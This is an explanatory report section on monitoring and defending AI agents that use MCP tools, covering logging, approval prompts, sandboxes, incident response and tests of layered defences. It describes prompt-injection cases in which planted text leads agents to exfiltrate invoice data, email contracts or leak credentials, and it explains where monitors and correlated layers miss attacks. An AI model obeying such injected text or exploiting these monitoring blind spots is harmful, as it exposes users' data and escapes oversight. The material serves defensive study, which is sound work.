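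Some departures from expected behaviour become visible only over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name in that request all look acceptable.

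One monitor records which data went into each file and compares the combined effect of an action with the user's original instructions. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the rate of harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. However, the monitor needs a complete record of what each tool does, and a malicious tool could hide some of its effects.

### Three places to watch

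| Place | What a monitor can record | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool call | The tool's name, arguments and result | What the tool's process does during or between calls |
| The operating system | Files opened, programs started and requests refused | The purpose of an action, and everything on a remote server |
| The network | Destinations and amounts of data, plus the contents if a proxy decrypts them | Damage to local files, and what a permitted service does with the data |

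The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The log should come from the messages exchanged between the agent and its tools. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), which tests MCP servers for security mistakes, warns that an agent's own account of its work can omit or misname tools.

The user can monitor only the calls and the connection to a remote server. When a tool runs locally, the operating system's records matter most for detecting attacks by the tool's own process, because it can steal a file before the agent first calls the tool.

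### A log record for one call

Suppose the hostile weather tool returns a correct forecast but also tries to read Alice's login key. A record that combines all three places might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:14:07Z",
  "prompt_id": "p-318",
  "user": "alice",
  "server": "weather-server 1.4.2",
  "package_hash": "sha256:9c1e...",
  "mcp.method.name": "tools/call",
  "tool": "get_weather",
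  "arguments": { "location": "New York" },
  "decision": "allowed by standing rule",
  "result_hash": "sha256:4b7a...",
  "system_events": [
    { "action": "open file",
      "path": "/home/alice/.ssh/id_ed25519",
      "outcome": "refused" }
  ],
  "network_events": [
    { "host": "api.weather.example", "port": 443,
      "bytes_sent": 412, "outcome": "allowed" }
  ]
}
```

The call looks normal, and only the system event reveals the attack. The prompt ID links this record to everything else that followed Alice's request. Anthropic uses such an ID in the activity records that companies can export from Cowork. The name "mcp.method.name" comes from OpenTelemetry's *MCP*, a list of standard field names that lets records from different products be used together.

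Connecting system events to calls is harder because a local server usually handles all its calls in one process. The host has to match events to calls by time, and may match them incorrectly if calls overlap. The package described in pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026) passes an identifier inside each MCP message, so that the host's and server's records form a single trace. This helps with debugging an honest server, but a malicious one can write false records, so evidence about an untrusted tool should come from the host, the kernel and the proxy.

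Detailed logs also create a privacy problem. The arguments of an email call include the message, so anyone who can read the log can read Alice's mail. Current versions of Cowork leave arguments out of the exported records unless an administrator turns them on. Without the arguments, an investigator can tell that an email tool ran but not who received the email. A hash of the result doesn't fill this gap, because it can confirm that a saved copy is genuine but can't recover the text.

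In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Only 20% reported logging or auditing the agents' actions.

### Logging how tools use their privileges

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, built GrantBox, a test environment that records what tools do with the access they hold. They ran ten real MCP servers in a container, with 122 tools for managing cloud infrastructure, databases, email and local files. An interceptor recorded the servers' requests to outside services, including the functions they called, the authorisation steps and the parameters.

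The researchers generated 100 ordinary tasks, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious instructions to hide in outside content. They tested four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in two kinds of agent with no added defences. Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose each step as it went and 79.05% when it wrote a plan first, for an overall rate of 84.8%. Newer models may resist more of these attacks.

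These attacks misused access the tools already had, so a monitor that checked only declared permissions would probably have missed most of them. Attacks that tampered with a user's workspace, for example by mislabelling unfinished tasks, were among the most successful. Models were more likely to ask for confirmation before destroying data or disrupting infrastructure. The study did not test whether a monitor could detect the attacks in GrantBox's log.

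### Refused requests

On an unconfined machine, programs open thousands of files a day, and a monitor has to judge which accesses are suspicious. A sandbox makes some of these judgements much easier. For example, the weather tool has no reason to open Alice's login key, so a single refused attempt justifies stopping the tool.

A sandbox sometimes blocks harmless actions. Legitimate programs often look for optional settings files that the sandbox hides, and a new policy may omit access the tool needs. The host could log these refusals silently and raise an alarm only when a tool tries to reach credentials, other users' files or unknown servers.

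A decoy can give a similar signal. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic staff shared the prompt that had worked in an internal chat. When they realised that some agents read the chat, they added a marker string so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. A fake key inside a tool's sandbox could serve the same purpose, since no legitimate task would use it.

### Blind spots inside a virtual machine

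A strong sandbox can also hide a tool from the people who want to monitor it. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to look for signs of attack. When Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, companies' security teams asked why their EDR software detected its virtual machine as a single program but couldn't see the files and processes inside. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* confirms that this results from the design.

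Anthropic's remedy is to let administrators export Cowork's event records, though it admits this is not the same as live monitoring. A company could also run a monitoring program inside the virtual machine, but a tool that took over the guest kernel could disable it. Monitoring the network connection and shared folders from outside is more robust, but it shows only what enters or leaves the virtual machine.

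An attacker who is already on the machine could also exploit the blind spot by replacing the files from which Cowork's virtual machine starts. The attacker could then run code in later sessions where EDR software can't inspect it by default. Elastic's *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper* describes a detection rule that searches for unexpected changes to those files every five minutes.

EDR software can observe Cowork's local MCP servers, because they now run outside the virtual machine. A separate sandbox that uses the host's kernel, such as Seatbelt on macOS, could confine the servers and keep their processes visible to the host.

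### Human approval as monitoring

An approval prompt is a form of monitoring in which a person compares each action with what they wanted. It works only if the application shows the prompt and the person reads it.

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source programs that use MCP servers. Only 37.2% had an approval step that stops a tool call until the user responds. Users could enable or disable servers or tools in advance in 77.2% of the programs, but 20% had neither control, so the model could run any tool without a check. The study found logging in 90.8%, but it counted programs that logged only part of the process, such as connecting to a server. The sample also includes developers' testing tools, where approval prompts may be less important.

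People approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. Showing people a request they should refuse would be a better test of how carefully they review prompts.

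Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work, but the decline within a session is still worrying.

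Care in one kind of checking doesn't seem to carry over to another. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The most common type was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, which 36% of developers often approved without close review.

### Whether fewer prompts make people more careful

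Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The decline among the paid testers suggests that fewer prompts should help. But even early in a session, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so preventing fatigue would still leave most of the problem.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. A second group had a model handle eight safe actions for them. A third group set rules in advance, such as "never" or "ask me" for spending money.

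| Group | Average prompts | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model handled safe actions | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The last figure is hard to interpret because people who set standing rules received prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask me". Comparing the other two groups is fairer, because everyone in them had to decide on the same seven unrequested actions. People with fewer prompts were no more careful, but 18 actions may be too few to produce the fatigue that builds up over weeks of work.

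The content of approval prompts may matter more than their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found uninformative prompts in 31. One example is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of the reports, some of which also involved uninformative prompts.

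Hossain and colleagues tested four approval prompts on 80 volunteers. With a short description of the next action, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact arguments reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. With a fourth prompt, which gave the same facts as the log but connected the relevant events and stated their combined effect, people approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance, but the benefit of adding information is clearer.

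Decisions took a median of 33.2 seconds with the better prompt and 16.3 seconds with the short one. At those speeds, 100 short prompts would take about 27 minutes. If a sandbox removed 84 of them, the user could answer the other 16 with the better prompt in about nine minutes. Reducing the number of prompts can therefore give users time to approve actions carefully, but the application also has to ask better questions.

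*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that replacing prompts with a sandbox can improve safety even if users become no more careful, provided somebody has configured the sandbox correctly.

Anthropic has also begun to replace human approval with a classifier called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported.

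### Responding to an unexpected action

The first step is to stop the tool. For a local server, this means ending its process and any programs it started, then disabling it in the host application so it doesn't restart. Disconnecting from a remote server stops new data from reaching it, but its operator can still use any token the server holds. The user should also end the agent's session, because hostile text may remain in the model's context.

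Next, Alice should revoke the tool's credentials, including refresh tokens, at the services that issued them. She should also replace any other secret the tool could have read, even if the log doesn't show that it did. The NSA notes that the core MCP specification doesn't require services to support revocation, so some may not be able to cancel a token before it expires. Cowork gives each session's virtual machine its own limited token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's other access.

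The third step is to discard the sandbox, since the tool may have changed its own program files. An investigator should first save the logs and a copy of the disk. The replacement should start from a clean, checked package. GrantBox rebuilds its container in this way after a harmful test, but this doesn't restore a deleted cloud database or recall an email. Files in shared folders also survive the rebuild, as do notes that the agent saved for later sessions, so somebody has to check both separately.

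The fourth step is to find out what the tool reached. The log shows the minimum it could have reached, and the sandbox's policy and the tool's credentials set the maximum. If the log shows that the tool read one project file but the policy allowed it to read the whole folder, Alice should treat the whole folder as exposed unless she is sure the log is complete. She should also check calls to other tools in the same session, because hostile text may have made the agent misuse them.

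The last step is to warn others, including the tool's publisher, the registry, colleagues who use the tool and anyone whose data it exposed. The warning should give the tool's exact version and hash or, for a remote server, its address. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of all MCP tools and their versions. This inventory lets a company find other affected machines quickly.

The search is difficult without an inventory. Majeed and colleagues found that 85.2% of applications store their list of servers in a file, but only 30.7% of those use the most common file name, mcp.json. They also note that MCP servers have no dedicated vulnerability database. General databases can cover servers distributed as packages, as they did with postmark-mcp, but a remote server may have no package to list.

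### Harmful calls that look normal in the log

Investigators may find nothing wrong even in a complete log of tool calls, because the log doesn't record whether the user wanted each action. Suppose hidden text on a web page causes Alice's agent to email a contract to an address that resembles a supplier's. The log shows Alice's account, an approved tool, a valid address and a successful result. Anthropic describes the record of such an attack as "a successful, authorized API call".

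Saving the user's request and the full tool results would help an investigator find the hidden text, or notice that Alice never mentioned the address. But someone first has to suspect that call among thousands of ordinary ones, and by then the agent has already sent the contract. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model, despite the delay, and says a small, fast model can do this.

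Some harm leaves no trace on the user's side. If Alice sends a document to a remote translation tool, the operator can return a correct translation and secretly keep or sell a copy of the document. Alice's host, operating system and network proxy would record the same events as they would if the operator were honest.

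## How much protection the layers give together

An attack on a layered system succeeds only if it gets past every layer in its way. Let $F_1$ mean that the first layer fails to stop the attack, $F_2$ that the second fails, and so on. The chance of success against $n$ layers is then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times \dots \times P(F_n \mid F_1, \dots, F_{n-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the share of attacks the second layer misses among those the first has missed. If the layers fail independently, this share equals the second layer's ordinary miss rate, and multiplying the ordinary miss rates gives the right answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this product the claim behind layering, and says it needs correcting when the layers don't fail independently.

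### An illustrative calculation

Suppose three layers each miss 20% of attacks, an invented figure. If the layers fail independently, 0.8% of attacks get through all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

Now suppose that 10% of attacks defeat all three layers, perhaps because they use only access that the tool was properly given. Each layer also misses one in nine of the other attacks, independently of the rest. Its total miss rate is still 20%, but the share of attacks that get past all three is

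$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.101$$

or about 10.1%, nearly 13 times as many as before. Testing each layer separately would give 20% in both cases. The difference appears only in the later terms of the formula. The second layer misses 56% of the attacks that got past the first, and the third misses 91% of those that got past both.

A fourth layer that also missed 20% of attacks would reduce the share missed by every layer from 10.1% to 2.0% if its misses were independent of the others, but only to 10.0% if it had the same blind spot.

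These averages are too optimistic if attackers know which attacks belong to the 10%, because they can use only those and succeed every time. Attackers can also try repeatedly. At 0.8% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have a 55% chance of at least one success. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures.

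### Why layers fail together

A common-mode failure is one cause that defeats several layers at once. Agent systems have several likely causes:

- One administrator may approve tools, issue tokens, write sandbox policies and manage the logs. An attacker who takes over that person's account can weaken all of these protections.
- One proxy may enforce the egress allowlist, add credentials, check requests and record connections. A single bug could affect all four jobs.
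- One language model may review a tool's code, write its sandbox policy and judge its calls. If it misunderstands what the tool does, it may make the same mistake each time.
- One over-wide grant can mislead several layers. If a manifest wrongly lets a maps server read the user's whole home folder, the sandbox allows the theft of a private file, and a monitor that compares actions with the manifest raises no alarm.

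In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks on agents' actions make the same mistakes. Yang tested four language models acting as judges and a set of 174 text-matching rules on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

Two of the judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions (10.5%), counting a referral to a human as a catch. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have missed about six of the same actions, but they missed 29 of the same ones (5.2%). Three judges from one company all missed the same 26 actions, when about one would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Using judges from different companies helped little. However, the rules and one judge missed only seven of the same actions, close to the eight expected if their mistakes were independent.

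For two layers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact relationship:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two layers' results, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. When $\rho = 0$, the formula gives the simple product. The two judges that missed 29 actions together have a correlation of about 0.43. This is close to the 0.44 between any two layers in the invented example above, so that example is realistic for a stack of AI judges.

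Yang also found that making one layer more accurate may not help the whole stack. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's own misses by about a fifth, but they caught nothing that three judges together had missed.

Rules plus a judge may not work this well everywhere. On 87 dangerous actions, mostly in areas the rules did not cover, the rules missed 53%. On another team's collection of risky commands, the overlap between rules and judges was about halfway between independence and the maximum possible. Yang's tests also included no attacker who adapted to the checks and no sandbox. A sandbox enforces its limits without interpreting text, so it seems unlikely to share many of a judge's mistakes, unless the judge's model also writes the sandbox's policy.

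Similar problems can arise when AI writes the protective software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus with 48 programs that coding agents wrote from the same specification. The programs came from 23 models and used three programming languages but still had substantial common-mode failures. A company that has AI write its proxy, its scanner and the tests for both may therefore get less independence than it expects.

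### Which layers affect which routes

The table below rates each layer against the three routes to harm, assuming that the layer works as designed and that every local tool has its own sandbox. Authorisation here means token scopes and rules on tool calls, while file and network permissions count as part of the sandbox.

| Layer | Process route: the tool's own code does harm | Text route: the tool's text misleads the model | Credential route: the tool misuses access it was given |
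| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authentication | Limits: a hash reveals an altered package, but not one that was hostile when approved | Limits: a hash reveals a changed description, but not hostile text in results | Limits: it keeps out impostors and unknown callers, but an approved tool keeps its access |
| Authorisation | Does not affect: token scopes apply to online services, not local files | Limits: a misled model can use only the access its tools have | Limits: narrow scopes reduce the damage, but misuse within them remains possible |
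| Validation | Limits: a scan may find hostile code, but not code the tool downloads later | Limits: filters catch some planted instructions and miss others | Limits: a proxy can refuse an extra email recipient if someone has written that check |
| Monitoring | Limits: an alarm can stop the tool, perhaps after the first theft | Limits: a call may stand out if it doesn't fit the user's request | Limits: the user can revoke a token after detecting misuse, which often looks normal |
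| Sandbox | Stops: the operating system refuses files and addresses outside the policy | Limits: the text still reaches the model, but other tools' sandboxes restrict what they can do | Limits: it can keep a key out of the tool's reach, but the tool can still use the key through a supervisor |

Only one of the fifteen cells is marked "stops", and that rating applies only to local tools and depends on a good policy and a sandbox without exploitable flaws. Even then, *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that hidden side effects within the granted permissions remain possible.

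On the text and credential routes, protection has to come from several partial layers whose failures don't overlap too much. But many current checks share a weakness. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) observes that MCP safeguards mostly inspect one exchange at a time and keep no record of earlier ones, so a server that behaves well at first and turns hostile later may pass several of them. *MCPHunt* (2026) gives the example of reading private data in one call and writing it elsewhere in the next, where each call looks harmless on its own. In a pilot test, a guard that tracked data between calls reduced the share of unsafe runs from 79.5% to 51.3%.

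### What existing MCP defences cover

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks by the part of an MCP system that should stop them. Each attack has a primary place of defence, the earliest point where someone can realistically prevent it, and a secondary place that limits the damage if the first defence fails. For a rug pull, the primary place is the registry. The registry can check only what the tool looks like when its author submits it, so the host application is the secondary place.

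The researchers then examined 13 defences, mostly scanners, gateways and runtime filters. They counted an attack as covered if a defence was in a position to detect, block or constrain it.

| Primary place of defence | Highest coverage by a single defence |
| --- | --- |
| Registry and supply chain | 100% (ToolHive) |
| MCP server and tool execution | 50% (MCP Guardian, ToolHive) |
| Network connection | 50% (MCP-Gateway) |
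| Language model | 44% (MCIP-Guardian, MCP-Guard) |
| Host application | 38% (MCP-Gateway) |
| MCP client software | 36% (MCP Guardian, MCP-Defender, AIM-MCP) |

These percentages measure claimed capability, and a scanner gets full credit for an attack even if it misses most real examples. They also conflict with other parts of the paper. In the summary, ToolHive covers every registry attack, but in the attack-by-attack table it covers none. According to the text, only MCP-Gateway covers any network attacks, but two other defences score 25% each in the summary.

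The general pattern is more believable than the exact figures. Developers have focused on inspecting tools and their descriptions, which are easy to examine, and have done less in the host application, where the model's decisions become actions. For example, the detailed table lists no defence against control-flow hijacking, in which planted text redirects an agent's sequence of tool calls. The 13 defences don't include research sandboxes such as AgentBound, so the analysis covers little of the work on confining a tool's process.

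Chu surveyed 116 papers and sorted them by the part of the agent an attack targets and how long the attack takes to act. Seven of the 28 combinations of target and timescale had no published defence, and three of those seven had documented attacks. The combinations without a published defence include attacks on the wider tool supply chain that develop over several sessions. One person did the sorting, and the survey left out most company reports, so it may have missed some defences in commercial use.

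### The NSA's recommendations

The NSA argues in its May 2026 guidance that MCP spread faster than its security model developed. The agency criticises optional access control, weak approval procedures, unclear rules for how long tokens last, and poor logs. The table below matches its nine recommendations with the layers.

| Recommendation | Layer it mainly strengthens | What can still get through |
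| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose maintained projects and review their code strictly | Validation | Well-hidden hostile code |
| Separate tools and data by sensitivity, and filter outgoing connections | Authorisation and sandbox | Misuse of a permitted service |
| Check parameters against schemas, expected ranges and context | Validation | Harmful requests that look valid |
| Confine each tool and deny access it doesn't need | Sandbox | Hostile text and misuse of remote accounts |
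| Sign messages, and add expiry times and protection against replay | Authentication | Correctly signed messages from a malicious server |
| Treat every tool's output as untrusted and filter it | Validation | Disguised instructions and false information |
| Log every call and connect the logs to existing monitoring | Monitoring | Harmful calls that look normal |
| Track and patch vulnerabilities | All layers | Unknown flaws |
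| Scan the network for open or unauthorised MCP servers | Authentication and monitoring | Approved servers that turn hostile |

Together, the recommendations address all five layers, and some are more precise than the usual advice. For example, the NSA suggests that an outgoing proxy allow only specific web addresses and types of request. Such a proxy could have blocked the file uploads in Claude Cowork, which went to an approved domain, if it could decrypt the traffic and its rules didn't allow uploads.

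The NSA's advice is weakest on credentials. It describes the GitHub server's blanket access as a real security problem, but its nine recommendations don't include issuing narrower tokens. An organisation could follow all nine and still give an email or code-hosting tool far more access than it needs. The NSA also warns that trusted servers can change without fresh approval, but it doesn't recommend comparing tool definitions with the approved versions.

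The NSA prefers local MCP servers for private data because the data then doesn't have to go to an outside operator. But moving a tool from a remote server to an unconfined local one could increase the harm the tool can do, so this advice depends on the NSA's separate advice on sandboxing.

### The costs of adding layers

Simple checks add little delay. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), four protections added 225 ms to a six-agent workflow that normally took 4.8 seconds. Checks that use a language model can be much slower. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a pair of defences that reviewed proposed tool calls and cleaned tool results. Average time per harmless task rose from 15 to 935 seconds, and the agent used about three times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

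Complexity can be a more serious problem, because one defence may break another. Chen and colleagues tested 65 combinations of one to four defences against prompt injection and compared them with an undefended agent. The table shows two of the combinations. The first marks where tool results begin and end and restricts which tools the agent can use. The second marks untrusted text, checks proposed calls and cleans tool results twice.

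| Set-up | Harmless tasks completed | Standard attacks that succeeded | Attacks tailored to the set-up that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 80.0% | 13.3% | Not applicable |
| Two defences | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Four defences | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

The four-defence stack blocked every standard attack, but it left the agent able to do almost nothing. Against tailored attacks, it gave no more protection than the two-defence stack. Each figure for tailored attacks comes from 100 runs, so small differences could have gone unnoticed.

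Most of the four-defence stack's failures on harmless tasks (30 of 38) came from interactions between the defences. In a related case, one defence marked untrusted text by adding characters to it, which changed the file number "3" into a longer string, and the file tool then reported that no such file existed. Preserving information about where cleaned text came from raised the stack's completion rate from 5% to 35%, which is still very low.

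None of these combinations included an operating-system sandbox. A sandbox doesn't rewrite text, so it should avoid this kind of conflict, but it can still interfere with other layers, as Cowork's virtual machine did with security monitoring.

A new layer can also lead people to rely less on the old ones. Anthropic says that a tight boundary lets users relax their oversight, and it offers a container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without approval for each action. This may be a good trade, since people approve most dangerous requests anyway. But if the sandbox replaces human approval, counting both as layers overestimates the protection.

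Protective software may itself give attackers a way in. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package, which connects programs to language models. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM says it believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its automated build process. The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because it pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

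The scanner's role in that attack is a good reason to give security software as few permissions as possible. The NSA also advises caution with security proxies designed for MCP, which it considers immature. Anthropic's custom proxy shows that such software can fail.

These drawbacks are a reason to choose layers carefully. A second language model that reads the same text as the first may add delay and create a false sense of security. An access token with narrower permissions reduces the damage even when every judgement about a tool is wrong, and it adds no delay. A sandbox adds some new code, but it is the only layer in the table that can stop an attack by a tool's own process, so it is worth the added complexity, at least for local tools from unknown authors.

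### Tests of combined defences

No published study appears to have tested all five layers together against hostile tools and measured how often each layer fails after the others have failed. Several studies have tested parts of such a system.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MCPSec, which combines six protections, reduced the average success rate of attacks on an MCP benchmark from 53.7% to 12.4%. The protections include limits on what each server can do, labels showing where messages came from, and a block on moving data between servers without the user's permission. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* combined signed messages, cleaned inputs, restricted privileges and a search for unusual behaviour, but did not include a sandbox. This combination reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. The two studies used different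 attacks, so these figures don't show which combination is better.

The closest test of a full system is SafeClawArena, from *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026). It covers OpenClaw, an agent platform that runs continuously on a user's machine, and two related platforms. The researchers ran 406 attacks in containers where they had planted fake credentials for the agent to leak. Some attacks used malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, or malicious plugins, whose code runs inside the agent platform itself. Others used poisoned documents, altered memory or careless handling of credentials.

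One platform, SeClaw, had eight of the eleven defences the researchers looked for, including a Docker sandbox, checks on skills and memory, and execution logs. Its effect depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded on OpenClaw | Attacks that succeeded on SeClaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 52.2% |
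| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.9% |

Malicious plugins succeeded every time on the other two platforms, whichever model the agent used, because their code never passed through the model. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins that come with skills. Removing the feature worked better than most of the active defences. SeClaw's protection of stored memory lowered the success rate of the attacks it targeted by only one percentage point, and its input filter lowered the rate by six points for those it targeted.

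Some changes moved the harm elsewhere. SeClaw replaced free-form notifications with a structured tool call that had a required message field. Gemini 3.1 Pro had often removed credentials from its notifications on OpenClaw, but on SeClaw it put the credentials in the new field. Attacks through documents succeeded against that model 58% of the time on OpenClaw and 71% on SeClaw.

SafeClawArena compares whole platforms, so it can't separate the sandbox's effect from that of the other defences and the missing features. To estimate each term in the formula, researchers would have to run the same hostile tools with different layers switched on and off, and record which attacks got past each layer. Five layers have 32 combinations. Researchers would also have to tailor the attacks to each combination, since the tailored attacks in *DefenseComposer* succeeded against stacks that had looked almost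 perfect.
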